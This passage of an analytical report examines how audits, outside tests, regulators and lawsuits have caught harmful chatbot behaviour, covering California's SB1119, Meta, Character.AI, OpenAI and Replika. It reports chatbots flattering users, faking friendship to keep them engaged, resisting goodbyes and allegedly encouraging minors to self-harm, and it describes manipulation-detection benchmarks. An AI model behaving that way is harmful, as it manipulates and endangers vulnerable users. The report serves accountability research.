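Lawmakers weakened the bill shortly before they passed it. Successive CalMatters (2026) summaries show that the last amendments removed punitive damages, the automatic filing of full audit reports with the attorney general, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates those amendments to August 28, the date of OpenAI's letter.

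Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that it's unclear what part, if any, OpenAI's chief executive played in the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom spoke directly that week. The shared date doesn't show that OpenAI requested the amendments, but it means the company may have been endorsing the weaker version.

The general duty could have covered techniques that the law doesn't name, such as levels and streaks. Operators still have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they identify. But a company that never tests whether streaks harm children may not identify that risk, and the law doesn't require audits until 2029.

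## What audits, outside tests and lawsuits have caught

California's first independent audits of children's chatbots aren't due until 2029. Until then, users, reporters, researchers and courts will mostly have to catch chatbots that harm people or break their rules. Enforcement works well if it finds the problem quickly, costs the company a significant amount relative to its income, and leads to a better product.

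### Who found the problems

| Problem | Who first made it public | What people inside the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 | Users, within days | Testers felt before the release that something was off |
| ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine | His parents, in their lawsuit | Unclear |
| Sexual role play between Meta's chatbots and minors | Reporters | Staff had argued about romantic chatbots for minors a year earlier |
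| Zuckerberg's reported rejection of parental controls | New Mexico's attorney general, in a lawsuit | Staff had pushed for the controls |
| Grok's undressing of real people | Users of X | X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers |
| Companion apps' manipulative replies to a goodbye | Academic researchers | Unclear |
| Claude's sycophancy about relationships and spirituality | Anthropic | Anthropic ran the study itself |
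| Character.AI's alleged encouragement of a teenager's suicide | His mother, in her lawsuit | Unclear |

No independent auditor exposed any of these problems. Auditors had little opportunity to do so, because hardly any law required an independent check of how a chatbot treats its users. The list is biased toward failures, since a problem that a company found and fixed without announcing it would not become public.

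Employees at OpenAI, Meta and X raised concerns before the public did. An auditor would have had a good chance of finding the problems by reading those employees' messages, but might have missed them by reading only the companies' written policies.

### The assessments of Facebook's privacy program

Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had to get an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, subject to the FTC's approval. The firm concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough during the two years ending in February 2017.

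During those two years, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on Facebook users through an app developer. The scale of the leak became clear only in March 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee talked to reporters. Facebook estimated that the leak affected up to 87 million people.

The assessors mainly checked whether the controls Facebook had described were operating. In a 2018 analysis, the lawyer Megan Gray objected that such assessments often relied on the company's own assertions. An assessor can confirm that every listed control works and still miss a danger that none of them covers. Similarly, an auditor who checked Meta's chatbots against its 2025 rulebook would have passed romantic conversations with children.

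In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and strengthened the assessments by requiring assessors to gather and test their own evidence instead of relying primarily on what managers told them.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that helps employers choose job candidates. Employers that use such software must have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The employer or the software's vendor usually picks and pays the auditor, who can't have a financial interest in either company.

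The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the law doesn't require employers to stop using software with a low ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. Chatbot laws with narrow definitions could create the same problem.

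In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years, perhaps because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved. People who are enjoying a conversation with a flattering chatbot are also unlikely to complain.

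### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, often a large accounting or consulting firm. The auditor checks whether the platform meets each of its duties under the act and gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative conclusion, the platform has a month to explain how it will fix the problem or why it won't.

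These duties include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being, so the audits can cover designs that keep people scrolling. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors failed several platforms on individual duties. The European Commission had already opened proceedings that year over the main concern about engagement, possibly addictive design, at TikTok in February and at Facebook and Instagram in May.

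Auditors can't easily do more on this subject, because the act doesn't specify when a design becomes too addictive. Confirming that a company wrote a risk assessment is much easier than showing that its conclusions are wrong. Auditors paid by the company also have a reason not to press a debatable objection. Nelson and colleagues found a similar weakness in accounting, where auditors were tougher on small clients.

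The best defense of audits is that they may prevent problems nobody hears about. A company expecting an audit might drop a risky feature, leaving the auditor nothing to report. California's law may eventually let researchers test this. Smaller operators don't need audits until 2032, so from 2029 researchers could compare them with larger ones, although there may be too few companies for a clear answer.

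### Outside tests of engagement tactics

Researchers can test a public chatbot without the company's permission. *DarkBench* (2025) is a set of 660 prompts for detecting manipulative behavior, including flattery, favoring the developer's own products, and "user retention", which means falsely presenting the chatbot as a friend. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models from five developers and had three other models judge the replies.

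On average, 48 percent of replies contained the behavior the prompt was designed to detect. Rates varied considerably between developers. Meta's Llama 3 70B tried to build a false friendship in 97 percent of the relevant conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 3 models had the lowest rates overall. These differences suggest that the behavior isn't inevitable in a chatbot.

DarkBench's percentages don't show how often users meet such behavior, because its prompts were written to provoke it. The paper also acknowledges that its choice of categories may reflect the researchers' own views. Sycophancy appeared in 13 percent of DarkBench's cases, compared with 51 percent of the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used. A company could pass one test and fail the other with the same product. DarkBench also warns that someone could use its prompts to train a more manipulative model.

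Tests like this can catch a tactic that a company's rules allow, including one that the company deliberately left out of them. *SpecEval*, by contrast, measures whether a company follows its own rules.

### Testing again after a promised fix

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer. According to the group's report, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, 53 percent of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 43 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99 percent of its replies, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o.

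The second result is a large change in a habit that could lengthen conversations, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was manipulating anyone, because an invitation to continue can be useful. OpenAI replied that the group had tested the version for developers instead of ChatGPT, and that the results didn't reflect improvements made in early October. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 did show large gains between August and October. Rerunning the 120 prompts in ChatGPT would have been a good way to settle the disagreement.

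Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented or famous characters, introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. The following year, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on the app for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about 13 an hour, including sexual ones and attempts to keep the child from leaving. The testers were looking for harmful interactions, so ordinary children may have encountered fewer, but a safeguard for teenagers should still work when a teenager tests its limits.

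In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The groups' report may have contributed, but the company was also facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

Outside tests are fast. Within weeks of X announcing new limits on Grok, Reuters reporters showed that it still sexualized photos of real people. But testers can't see why a product behaves as it does or compel the company to act. They can count how often GPT-5 invites users to continue a conversation, but only OpenAI's records could show whether engineers chose that behavior because it raised engagement.

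### What New Mexico won from Meta

Lawsuits can bring those records to light. New Mexico's attorney general used discovery to get messages in which Meta's staff argued about chatbots and teenagers. Discovery is the stage before a trial when each side must hand over evidence. The messages show disagreements between managers and safety staff that no outside test could have revealed. But the state sued in December 2023, and the messages, mostly from early 2024, became public only in January 2026. Discovery also generally begins after someone believes that harm has already happened.

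In March 2026, jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Of the total, $420 million is for treatment services for young people.

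The judge also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict chatbots, show warnings, and hide "like" counts unless a parent reveals them, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The time limit is about three hours a day, which is looser than the two hours California will allow for companion chatbots.

The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal. The restriction on romantic chats may not change much at first, because Meta had already stopped teenagers from using its AI characters in January. It would matter more if Meta restored their access, since a court could then enforce a limit that had been voluntary.

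Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms. He reasoned that restricting only Meta would harm it, because other platforms use them too. That reasoning is fair to Meta, but it makes suing one company a poor way to remove an engagement tactic that the whole industry uses.

### How the penalties compare with Meta's profits

Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion. The table compares it with three outcomes from 2026, only one of which involved chatbots at all.

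| Outcome | Amount | Share of Meta's 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's child safety case | $942 million | 1.6% |
| Settlement with 48 states over child safety | Up to $18 billion over ten years | At most 3% a year on average |
| New Mexico's privacy case | $25 billion | 42% |

Meta earns $942 million in less than six days. Its shares fell by about half a percent after the August ruling and regained most of that the same day. The ruling could still influence Meta if investors expect other states to win similar amounts, or if the changes it requires reduce use of Meta's products.

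Later in August, Meta settled with 48 states. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that Meta agreed to default time limits for young users and that the deal needed a court's approval. New Mexico wasn't part of the settlement because its case had already gone to trial, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak. The full payment depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. That condition gives the states a reason to seek the same limits from Meta's competitors, which partly addresses Biedscheid's concern.

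The $25 billion penalty came from a separate lawsuit that New Mexico filed in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In September 2026, jurors found that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists the subjects of those statements, including privacy, hate speech, misinformation and Facebook's outside investigation of app developers.

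State law allows a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The jury multiplied the number of statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them and got more than 43 million violations. That count would have allowed a penalty of over $219 billion, but the judge set a lower amount. According to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), legal experts expect Meta to argue on appeal that only people who actually saw a statement should count, which could make the final amount much smaller.

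This way of counting matters for behavior rules because a published rule is also a public statement about a product. A company could face a large penalty if it promises that its chatbot won't flatter people and the chatbot does, but it may not if it never made the promise. Such cases could lead companies to keep their promises or to publish vaguer ones. OpenAI already warns readers that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, which would make it harder to prove that the spec misled anyone.

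### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. His mother sued that October. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, settled the lawsuit in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Around the same time they agreed to settle several other families' cases, on terms they didn't disclose.

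A settlement spares a family a long trial, but it leaves no finding about what the company did, and the evidence may stay private. The lawsuit still led several states to begin investigating Character.AI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, alleging that they designed a product that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". In October, the state released an unredacted version of its complaint. It describes chatbots that encouraged users to starve or cut themselves, and quotes a March 2025 email in which a user told the company that a chatbot had urged them to jump off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one direct warning. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear, so we can't tell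 from them how common such replies were.

In its child safety lawsuit against Character.AI and its founders, Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (December 2026) found no court ruling on the allegations.

Character.AI may be unable to pay a large penalty. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so it's unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

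According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims against it. The court scheduled an auction for December 1 and a hearing on the sale for December 3 and 4. If a buyer gets the chatbots without the legal claims, the penalties stay with the seller, which has little left to lose.

Attorneys general from 40 jurisdictions filed a notice in the case, warning that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors and asking for protections in any sale. Penalties are a weak deterrent here because Meta can easily afford a $942 million penalty and a bankrupt company may never pay its own.

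### Italy's fine and the FTC's inquiry

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the Replika app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check and didn't block people who revealed that they were children. An order like this can take effect before a court has decided whether anyone was harmed.

In April 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data, giving them inadequate information, and failing to check ages. Luka had introduced an age check by then, but the authority tested it and found several flaws. The case took more than two years and produced only a partial fix. It was also based on privacy law, which can stop a chatbot from using children's data but doesn't directly limit how clingy it is with adults.

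In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, develop the chatbots' characters, and test for harm to children. The agency can demand this information without first accusing a company of breaking the law or waiting for an injured user to sue.

This kind of inquiry can't impose a fine, though it can lead to a separate case. It may also be slow. The FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to provide similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. If a report on chatbots took as long, most of the chatbots people used in 2025 would be gone before it was published.

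### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight more states sued separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by endangering children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits, including one by Adam Raine's parents.

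The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. This is essentially the claim that commercial pressure favors the most engaging behavior. The states have some support in OpenAI's release of the flattering update in April 2025, but the company quickly withdrew it, which supports OpenAI's side.

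OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Those figures make it unlikely that the typical teenager is hooked, but they reveal little about the few who use ChatGPT most. If 98 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on it and two spend four hours, the average is 14.6 minutes. It would be more informative to know the distribution of use and how it changed when OpenAI released a more or less agreeable model.

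These cases are too recent to judge as successes or failures of enforcement. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months before the eight states sued, so any later improvement may not be due to the lawsuits. Their most important result could be discovery, which might reveal how much weight OpenAI gave to users' approval in training, and whether managers rejected a less engaging model that the company's testers considered safer.
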